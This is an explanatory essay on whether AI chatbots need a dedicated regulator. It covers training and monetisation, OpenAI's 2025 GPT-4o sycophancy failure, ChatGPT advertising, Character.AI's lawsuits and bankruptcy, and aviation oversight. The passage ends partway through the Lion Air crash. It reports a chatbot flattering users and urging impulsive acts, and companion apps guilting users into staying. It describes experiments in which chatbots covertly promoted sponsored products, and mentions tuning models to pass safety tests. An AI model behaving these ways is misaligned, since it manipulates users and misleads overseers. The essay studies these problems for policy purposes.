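# Should AI chatbots have their own regulator, and what could publicly governed models offer against commercial control?

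## How chatbots are made and sold, and the ways a state can oversee them

An AI chatbot is a service that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. It runs on a language model, a program that produces new text using patterns of language learned from an enormous number of examples. The best-known chatbot is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites a Microsoft estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users within three years.

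A few companies decide how most of these chatbots behave and earn money from their use. Some critics want a public regulator whose main job is AI. Others want public models, which public institutions would build or govern, so that the people running them answer to those institutions instead of to shareholders. Both approaches depend heavily on understanding how chatbots come to behave as they do, because a regulator can only oversee decisions it knows someone is making.

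### From model to chatbot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a product, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access, content filters and links to other software. It also divides the work of making such a product into stages.

Developers begin by gathering and cleaning text, much of it from across the internet. In pre-training, they feed it to the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce its mistakes. A leading system built from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason so few firms make one. The resulting model can continue a piece of text but is a poor assistant, so the developers train it further. In one standard method, people judge the model's answers,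 and more training makes the kind they preferred more likely. If the judges tended to prefer flattering answers, the chatbot will probably flatter its users. The company chooses the judges and writes their instructions, and users see neither.

Some companies also write down how they want the model to behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's public rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), ranks instructions by their source. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, rank highest. They are followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, then those of the developer (a business that builds its own product on the model), then the user's, and finally defaults that context alone can displace. The developer of a recipe app can therefore restrict the model to cooking, and the model should then decline a question about sport. Users may not know that other instructions outrank theirs. Some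 models also generate reasoning before they answer, which OpenAI withholds except in summary, partly because it may contain material that breaks the rules and partly for competitive reasons.

Dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of the Model Spec, the company's rules for its models, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anyone at the company may propose a change, and a group from across its departments approves the final text. The public can comment but has no vote. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the rules. Training may lag behind a new rule, or a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then break the rules in other situations. The company also says the rules leave out some internal policy and much of the product around the model, such as memory and monitoring.

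The adjustments continue after release. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that in January 2026 the company changed GPT-5.2's default personality to make it more conversational. That month it also shortened the model's reasoning time because users seemed to prefer faster answers, and it mistakenly did the same to the "Extended" setting, which is for people who want longer reasoning. It corrected the mistake about three and a half weeks later. In March it reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe" in another model's replies. OpenAI announced all of these changes, but someone who never read the notes would have had only a vague sense that the answers were different.

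Companies vary widely in how much they disclose. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies against 100 indicators of openness, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from the method, since they revised the indicators and added some firms with low scores, such as xAI at 14. But OpenAI's score fell 14 points and Meta's fell 29, and some companies stopped publishing information they had published before. The firms disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The three most open companies all sell mainly to businesses, perhaps because corporate buyers can insist on answers that individuals cannot.

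### Where the money comes from

Subscriptions are the simplest source of income. OpenAI offers a free tier and several paid ones, and when it released its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026, free users did not get access. Subscriptions reward a company for being useful, but also for making the free version feel inadequate and for encouraging a habit that is hard to drop.

When a company sells its model to other businesses, the buyer becomes a third party alongside the developer and the user. A shop that builds its help desk on the model pays for it, and the shop's instructions take priority over the customer's, though the two may well want different things. Advertisers pay for attention, so an operator funded by advertising has a reason to encourage long conversations and gather detailed knowledge of the user. It also has a financial interest in which products an answer mentions.

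Purchases inside the chat are newer. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino-language edition of its release notes, introduces ChatGPT Wallet in an entry for 13 November 2026. An AI agent finds an item such as a sweater or a hotel room, the user checks the merchant and the total and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, and the agent pays. The approval step guards against unwanted purchases, but it does little to stop the agent from favoring certain sellers in the options it shows, which any operator that earned a commission on sales would have a reason to do.

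OpenAI's rule on this conflict is that its models must not pursue revenue for OpenAI or for other companies that provide language models. In OpenAI's example, a free user who is short of money wonders about upgrading, and the model should say that the free plan may well be enough. The company has also said that it does not intend to optimise answers for revenue, or for time on the site that does not benefit the user. These commitments are more specific than most. But the rule covers what the model says, so it does not determine which features require payment, and it does not stop a car dealer from instructing the model to sell cars. OpenAI can also change the rule at any time.

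### Six arrangements

Most countries already have sector regulators, public bodies responsible for one industry or kind of harm, such as medicines, privacy or broadcasting. Proposals for regulating AI either build on these bodies or add something alongside them.

| Arrangement | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sector regulators alone | Each authority deals with AI only inside its own field | New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools that no independent auditor has checked for bias |
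| Sector regulators with a coordinator | A central office gives the authorities common principles and looks for gaps | The United Kingdom relies on its existing regulators, with central government coordinating |
| Dedicated regulator | A public body has AI rules as its main task | The European Union's AI Office oversees the companies that supply general-purpose models |
| Self-regulatory organisation | An industry pays for a body that sets and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public agency | FINRA polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission |
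| Prior approval (licensing) | A company may not release a product until an authority permits it | A drug company needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new medicine |
| Public option | A public body offers a service that people may choose alongside private ones | A university could offer a chatbot that runs on Apertus, a language model from Swiss public institutions |

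A country can combine several of these approaches. A sector regulator, a dedicated regulator or an industry's own body could each hold the power of prior approval. A public option involves no regulation, though its supporters hope it would discipline private firms by giving their customers an alternative.

### The model and its uses

The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all left AI mainly to existing agencies (MacCarthy, 2023, *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*). Laws on fraud, lending, hiring and faulty products apply whether or not a company used AI to break them. But those laws mostly concern particular uses, and a general chatbot can be used in thousands of ways.

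Suppose a man in Ohio asks the same chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood-pressure tablets, whether to move his retirement savings out of shares, and whether his landlord may keep his deposit.

The medical answer would most naturally fall to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A company selling a general assistant can deny that intention. Advice about shares falls to the Securities and Exchange Commission or a state securities regulator, whose rules cover those who give investment advice for pay, but lawyers could dispute whether selling chatbot subscriptions counts. No federal agency regulates legal advice. State courts and bar associations decide who may practise law, and they wrote their rules for humans. The Federal Trade Commission could act on any of the three answers if the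 company had deceived customers about what its product can do.

If all three answers were wrong because training had taught the model to agree with whatever the user seemed to hope was true, each authority might force a correction in its own field, but none on the list is responsible for examining the training.

The case for overseeing the model itself is that a flaw in it can pass into every product that runs on it, so one repair at the source may fix them all. But Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI Policy* that nobody has a good definition of "safe enough" for something with so many purposes, and that developers may tune a model to pass the required tests without making it any safer. Safety is easier to define and test for a particular use. For example, a regulator can set a maximum error rate for a diagnostic tool and check it against real patients.

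MacCarthy wants a new digital regulator to cover social media, search engines, online marketplaces, app stores and advertising technology, with full power over the use of AI in those industries but none over general-purpose models as such. He leaves open whether a separate agency should regulate the models. The boundary between models and their uses seemed clearer in May 2023, when he was writing, than it does now that ChatGPT searches the web and pays merchants.

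### One body or many

The best argument for a single body is the shortage of people who can do the work. Few specialists can examine a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and a dozen agencies cannot each expect to hire a team of them. Supporters of a central agency, such as the economist Anton Korinek, imagine a pool of technical knowledge that other regulators could draw on. Its staff would need to understand machine learning very well but would not need to know much about medicine or banking. A central body could also oversee model training, which none of the Ohio man's authorities did. He could send his complaint to one office, and because that office received every complaint, it might notice that three odd answers had a common cause.

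A medicines regulator, however, already knows what a dangerous dose is. It has staff, testing methods and enforcement powers, and often needs no new law. This is Curl and Rozenshtein's main reason for thinking well of sector agencies. Having many regulators also provides a backup, because if the only AI regulator is slow, short of money or too friendly with the companies, there may be nobody else to act.

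The last of those dangers is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Curl and Rozenshtein raise it as a weakness of sector regulators, which grow close to their industries over the years. It is probably a bigger worry for a dedicated AI regulator, which would deal with a handful of very rich companies, recruit from them and rely on them for much of its information. Drug companies can capture a medicines agency, but that agency would still have no particular reason to be lenient with a chatbot.

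The shortage of experts is mainly a reason for a central body to oversee models. Existing agencies know their own fields, which matters mostly for overseeing how the models are used. A country could sensibly divide the work this way, but it would have to decide who passes information to whom and whose decision stands when they disagree.

### Five questions to ask of any regulator

A public body's name doesn't reliably show what powers it has. In 2023 some American experts cited the European Union's planned AI Board as a precedent for a US agency, but MacCarthy pointed out that the board appeared to be purely advisory. Five questions give a better idea of what a body can do.

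Regulators differ in whether they can act before harm occurs. Prior approval is the strongest power of this kind, while the power to demand tests or suspend a service is weaker but still useful. A regulator that can only fine a company afterwards has to wait until someone is hurt. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made before the evidence is available may be useless or harmful, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed.

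A regulator that reads only what companies publish knows about as much as a diligent journalist. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) sets out what else companies must tell the EU's AI Office about their most powerful models if they sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They must describe the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. They must also hand over the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything. Chan reads the system prompt requirement as covering every product in which the company itself uses the model, though generally not the prompts that other businesses write. From this the office can learn what a company intended, but to learn what happened it needs incident reporting, a duty or practice of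 telling an authority about failures and near misses. Incidents are hard to define for a product that people use for so many purposes.

A legislature that funds a regulator from taxes can cut its funding severely in the next budget. Industry fees are steadier, but they make the regulator depend on the prosperity of the firms it is supposed to restrain.

The government cannot dismiss the heads of an independent agency at will. Where it can, the heads may drop an investigation that a president or minister dislikes without being ordered to. But independence also gives voters less control over the agency.

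Every regulator's legal remit has limits. A medicines regulator may have no power to act when a lonely teenager becomes attached to a chatbot that makes no medical claims, and a regulator of frontier models may have no power over a small company that builds a companion app on an older model.

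## ChatGPT and Character.AI: what the profit motive did, and which authorities acted

The case for a new regulator depends on whether commercial control of chatbots has harmed people and how well existing authorities dealt with any harm. ChatGPT and Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, are good test cases because much of their history is public. OpenAI wrote a frank account of one failure in ChatGPT, and lawsuits and a bankruptcy have revealed much of what happened at Character.AI.

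### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it far too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

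The fault arose in the last stage of training, when OpenAI reinforces answers that score well on measures called reward signals. These may track whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe or whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

If a man writes that he is about to leave his job to sell candles, a reply with a question about his savings may get no rating, while a reply praising his bravery gets a thumbs-up. Over millions of conversations, the model learns to call people brave. OpenAI still considers this rating signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it thinks the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

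OpenAI had several chances to notice the flattery before it released the update. The model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery, although its Model Spec discouraged it. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concern against the good test results and user response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

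By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to the company. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for flattery, announce even subtle changes, and treat problems with a model's personality, and similar problems, as reasons to stop a launch.

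The account contains no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted flattery because it would bring in money. The company was pursuing users' approval, and a university that trained a model on thumbs-up clicks could make the same mistake. Still, a business with subscribers needs something very close to approval, and OpenAI let users' approval outweigh the judgement of its own experts. No authority was involved. OpenAI did not need permission to release the update, no American law required it to report the failure, and it published its explanation voluntarily.

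### Advertising arrives

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and advertising a "last resort" (quoted in Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026). On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing adverts to adults in the United States who used the free version of ChatGPT or Go, its cheapest subscription. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the more expensive subscriptions carry no adverts, and people on the free tier can refuse them if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI said that during the test it would not show adverts to users who gave their age as under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18, or place them near the topics of health, mental health or politics.

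ChatGPT's advertising business reached annualised revenue of $1 billion within 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief put the annualised rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) points out that the later figure may well fall back. OpenAI has projected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so advertising is still a small but fast-growing part of its income.

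ChatGPT keeps adverts out of its answers by using two separate computer systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). One system writes the reply. The other turns the conversation into search terms, looks for matching adverts, and has a separate language model nominate candidates. After checks on relevance and policy, an auction decides which advert appears and what the advertiser pays. The advert goes below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

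The current conversation influences which adverts a user sees, and past chats may too, depending on the user's settings and country. OpenAI says that adverts never influence ChatGPT's answers. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but cannot read anyone's chats.

Users have to take most of this on trust. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that outsiders cannot check whether answers favour a product without access to the training data and fine-tuning. The center also doubts that advertisers will be content with a labelled box for long. The formats have already begun to change. In October OpenAI introduced a visual advert that appears while ChatGPT generates an image, shown in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), and Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reported a test of adverts that appear while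 ChatGPT processes a request. Neither format changes an answer, but both give the company a small incentive to tolerate longer waits. OpenAI has also said it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to deal with users inside ChatGPT, without saying what those would be.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, could act if OpenAI secretly let adverts affect answers. OpenAI has promised so often and so plainly not to do this that the case would be fairly simple, but the breach would be hard to detect.

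### What experiments say about steering, clinging and flattery

Salvi and colleagues tested how much it would matter if a company let sponsors influence its chatbot's answers. They asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, which the readers could then keep or exchange for a dollar. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and assigned each person to either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

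| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

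The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that really were promoted, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Most participants noticed none. The labels had little effect on what participants chose, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was small enough to be chance. A law that only required chatbots to label sponsored recommendations might therefore do little good.

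The most useful comparison for judging ChatGPT is between the second and third rows. Moving sponsored books to the front of a chatbot's list barely changed what people chose, and the small rise over the search engine could have been chance. Instructing the model to sell those books more than doubled the rate at which people chose them. ChatGPT's adverts, which sit below the answer and have a neutral introduction, are much closer to the harmless first arrangement. If OpenAI's two systems are as separate as it says, the separation protects users from this kind of selling, but few users would notice if the systems ever merged.

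The researchers wrote the sales instructions themselves, so the experiment shows what a chatbot can do for a sponsor, but not whether any company has asked for it. The stakes were also low, and someone choosing a mortgage might be harder to persuade.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when users say goodbye to companion apps on the market, which offer friendship or romance. In data from three other chatbot services, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and the rate rose above half in some of the longest conversations. A farewell shows that the user is about to leave, which is when a business that depends on engagement would most like to stop them.

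Researchers audited six popular apps, including Character.AI, using GPT-4o to play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app responded with one of six kinds of emotional pressure, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a hint of something the user would miss. The researchers then tested the same tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective tactic made people engage up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye as they did without it. They stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment had little effect.

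Five of the six apps sold premium extras and three carried adverts, so most had a financial reason to keep people using them. That does not prove anyone designed the characters to pressure users into staying. A model that has learned from romantic fiction and plays a devoted girlfriend may produce a clingy goodbye without any instruction from the company. It is also unclear whether these tactics are good for business, because they made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it. But a company that reads its own chats can see how its characters respond when users try to leave. If it allows this behaviour to continue because the usage figures look healthy, users are no better off than if someone had planned it.

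Flattery seems to be good for business. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, those who talked to a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. These results closely match the thumbs-up story. They don't show what any company intended, but they suggest that a company that gives people what they rate highly will end up with a flattering model even if it doesn't mean to, and that its customers are unlikely to complain.

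### Character.AI, from the first deaths to the auction

Character.AI opened to the public in 2022. Its users create chatbot characters, which have served as friends, therapists and romantic partners to many people under 18. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had been using the app, died by suicide in November 2023. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, describes Setzer's mental breakdown as closely tied to his romantic and sexual relationship with one of the characters.

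Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in October 2024, along with Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders that summer. She accused Character.AI of releasing a dangerous product and designing it to keep children attached. The same day, the company announced a notice directing users to a suicide prevention line, a reminder after an hour of use, and changes to the model for minors. Two Texas families sued in December over harm to children who had survived, and the company added a separate model for teenagers and, later, reports for parents. Peralta's family sued in September 2025.

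In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the Setzer case. The companies had argued that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's words as speech. The judge was not prepared to accept this at that stage, and she allowed claims that treated the app as a defective product. The ruling is important for anyone hoping to sue a chatbot company, but it decided only that the case could continue.

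Character.AI announced the largest change in October 2025, when it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversation with its characters from late November. It attributed the decision partly to questions from regulators. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with the families on undisclosed terms. No court decided whether the app had caused a death, or whether its designers had put engagement ahead of safety.

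Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and set out to sell its assets, including users' chats. State attorneys general said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company had closed its main service to children almost a year earlier but, if those figures are right, had kept many of their chats.

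Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the first bid for the app and its data, offering $10 million. The company was one day old when Character.AI named it in court papers. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backers secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. The backers were Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. By then, 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale. An earlier group of 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for handling the data. In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract contained none of them.

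Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises not to transfer under-18 accounts or associated data to the buyer. The buyer will receive adults' chat histories so that those users can continue their conversations. The court still has to approve the sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026.

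### Who acted, and when

The figures in the table start from Setzer's death in February 2024 because it was the first of the deaths to become widely known. Starting from Peralta's death would add nearly four months to each figure.

| Authority | What it did about Character.AI | Approximate months after February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court in Florida | Received the Setzer suit in October 2024 and let most of it proceed in May 2025 | 8, then 15 |
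| Texas attorney general | Opened an investigation under state privacy and child safety laws in December 2024 | 9 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Ordered the company to supply information in September 2025 | 18 |
| California legislature | Passed SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026 | 19, then 22 |
| Kentucky attorney general | Sued under state consumer protection law in January 2026 | 22 |
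| Attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia | Set conditions for the sale of users' data by November 2026 | 32 |

Measuring these delays from Setzer's death is partly unfair to the authorities, because the public learned of it only from the lawsuit, eight months later. Texas opened its investigation within two months of the lawsuit. Regulators outside the United States also investigated, and Italy's data protection authority had acted against another companion app, Replika, in February 2023, a year before Setzer died.

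The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of breaking the law. It sent orders to seven firms, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, and asked how they made money from engagement, how they approved characters and what they did to measure harm to children. Those are the right questions, and few other American bodies could have compelled answers from all seven. But an information order cannot make a company change its product. The commission has to bring a case to do that, usually by arguing that a practice was unfair or deceptive, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of that kind.

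State attorneys general can also demand documents and go to court, and many state laws let them seek penalties immediately. Their powers end at the state border, so they often act in groups. In the bankruptcy, they could influence the outcome but not veto it. The draft contract did not include their conditions, but the final terms exclude the children's data, which was one of their main concerns. Their pressure probably contributed a lot to that exclusion, though the company does not say so.

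California's SB 243 was among the first American laws to deal specifically with companion chatbots. An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have and publish a procedure for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

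From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. This is a modest form of incident reporting. The reports will count referrals without describing what the chatbot had said beforehand, and the office cannot order changes. The duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows the user's age, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 may get little protection. The law also exempts chatbots used only for customer service, and it does not address training models to flatter users.

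These bodies differ in funding and independence. Congress funds the FTC through annual appropriations, partly offset by merger filing fees. A statute allows the president to remove its commissioners only for cause, but in March 2025 President Trump dismissed two of them without citing any. States fund their attorneys general, and voters elect them in 43 states, so neither the president nor the governor can dismiss them there. Having to win elections probably helps explain their interest in children's safety and may make them less interested in subtler harms.

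None of these authorities had the power to examine Character.AI before it opened to children or the right to hear from the company when a user came to harm, and none routinely sees how a model is trained. California's law now imposes a few duties in advance, but no one has the job of inspecting for compliance. Proposals for a federal agency aim to fill this gap.

### The case that existing law was enough

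Defenders of the present arrangement can call these events a success. A grieving mother sued a well-connected company without a special statute to rely on, and it began changing its product the same day. Within about a year it had barred children from its main service, and soon afterwards it paid to settle. Attorneys general pursued it under ordinary consumer law, a state legislature wrote a specific rule once it knew what had gone wrong, and the whole industry received a warning. Fear of losing users' trust was apparently enough to make OpenAI withdraw a bad GPT-4o update within days, faster than any agency would have managed. A licensing office set up in 2022 would have had to guess at dangers that few people foresaw, and might have kept useful products off the market in the meantime.

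Much of this is right. It is hard to name a regulator that would have moved Character.AI further than the lawsuits did.

But liability law could not help until a child was dead and a parent was willing to sue. It also depends on the defendant having money. A Chapter 11 filing halts most private lawsuits against the bankrupt company, and families who had not yet settled must seek payment alongside its other creditors. Government suits to enforce consumer law can continue, although collecting a penalty may be hard. Because the settlements ended the cases before trial, the public also lost a chance to learn how the company designed its characters and what it knew. Other companies learned that such a suit can be expensive, but not which design choices would have made them liable.

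The remedy also requires an injury that a court can recognise, such as a death. It does not cover a quarrel that two people never mend because a chatbot told each of them they were right, or a slightly worse hotel that an assistant recommends to earn a commission. If commercial pressure mostly causes small, widespread harms like these, there may never be a plaintiff.

Some of these problems could have been detected earlier without a new agency or special access. De Freitas and colleagues found the emotional pressure by talking to apps that anyone could download, and a state consumer protection office could run the same audit in a few weeks with a small staff. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but outsiders know about the new reward signal behind it only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

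## Aviation: certification, crash investigation and the Boeing 737 MAX

When an airliner crashes in the United States, a public body collects the wreckage and recordings, questions the engineers and publishes its findings, so the public does not have to wait for the manufacturer to explain what went wrong. No public body has that duty when a chatbot harms someone. People who want a dedicated AI regulator often cite aviation as a model. Aviation has an excellent safety record, but the same regulatory system approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes of that aircraft within five months.

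### How the system works

Congress set up what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. The FAA requires prior approval throughout the industry. A manufacturer needs one certificate for an aircraft's design, another for the factory and one for each finished aircraft. Airlines need a certificate to operate, and pilots and mechanics need licences. The FAA can also inspect, fine, order repairs or ground every aircraft of a type.

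The FAA's approval of new aircraft designs is the main template for *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models. Before testing begins, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on a list of requirements called the certification basis. Many are standard and precise. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and a twin-engined airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet up. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. The manufacturer then runs the tests and submits the results, and FAA pilots make flights to check them.

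The president appoints the FAA's administrator for five years but can dismiss them sooner. Most of the agency's money comes from taxes on tickets, freight and fuel, though Congress decides how much it may spend. The FAA also runs air traffic control, so it has to regulate itself in that field.

A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. It can demand documents and testimony, but it can only recommend changes. The FAA must answer each recommendation within 90 days and may refuse it. Congress made the board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that the board could criticise the FAA freely. Its official accident reports are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. Congress pays for the board out of general funds. By law, the president can remove its five members only for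 cause, but President Trump dismissed one of them, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued.

NASA collects reports of near misses. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and just cleared the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew that crashed. The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA has no power over pilots, so it took over the scheme in 1976. It removes names from the reports and circulates warnings. The FAA pays for the system and generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

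### The safety record, and who deserves credit for it

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight was one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77, one in 1.3 million in 1988–97 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The last period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

American airlines did better still. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, they had no major passenger crash for almost 16 years. *Certified Safe* counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, excluding cargo crews and foreign airlines. That run ended on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. American airlines had carried more than 10 billion passengers since 2010, so even with that collision, the risk was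 below one death per 100 million passengers.

The collision also exposed a weakness in how the system used its information, because the FAA had data on how often airliners and helicopters came close to each other near that airport and did not move the helicopter route. The NTSB found that between October 2021 and December 2024, an airliner and a helicopter came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

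Regulation explains only part of the long improvement in aviation safety. Jet engines fail much less often than the piston engines they replaced, and simulators let pilots practise emergencies that are too dangerous to rehearse in the air. Private engineers invented much of the equipment that warns crews of high ground. But the FAA made airlines install such warnings in the 1970s, and Congress required collision-avoidance equipment after a mid-air collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986. Careful airlines might have bought these devices anyway, but the rules ensured that their cheaper rivals did too.

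Airlines and manufacturers also have selfish reasons to avoid crashes. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) put Boeing's losses from the 737 MAX in the billions of dollars. In January 2021 the company agreed to pay over $2.5 billion more to settle a federal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. The prospect of such losses did not prevent the crashes, which were only a possibility when Boeing could already see what a delay would cost.

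Some of the improvement came from cooperation without new rules. In the late 1990s the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed a team to study past accidents and agree on remedies, which airlines mostly adopted voluntarily. By the team's own estimate, the risk of death on American airlines fell 83% in ten years. The FAA could have imposed a rule on any airline that refused, so this was not quite self-regulation.

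Barnett and Torra also found that passengers in the most dangerous group of countries faced more than 30 times the risk of those in the safest group. Airlines in both groups fly Boeings and Airbuses, so the aircraft cannot account for most of the gap. Regulation probably explains part of it, but rich countries also have better radar, airports and training, and nobody can reliably quantify regulation's share. Regulation helped most clearly by making every airline adopt what the best ones had learned.

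### What the 737 MAX's software did

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus, the A320neo. Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote a detailed account, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor on the side of the aircraft indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

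In October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them to use two switches that cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain wrote down several of the warnings but did not mention the switches. The next day a different crew flew the aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

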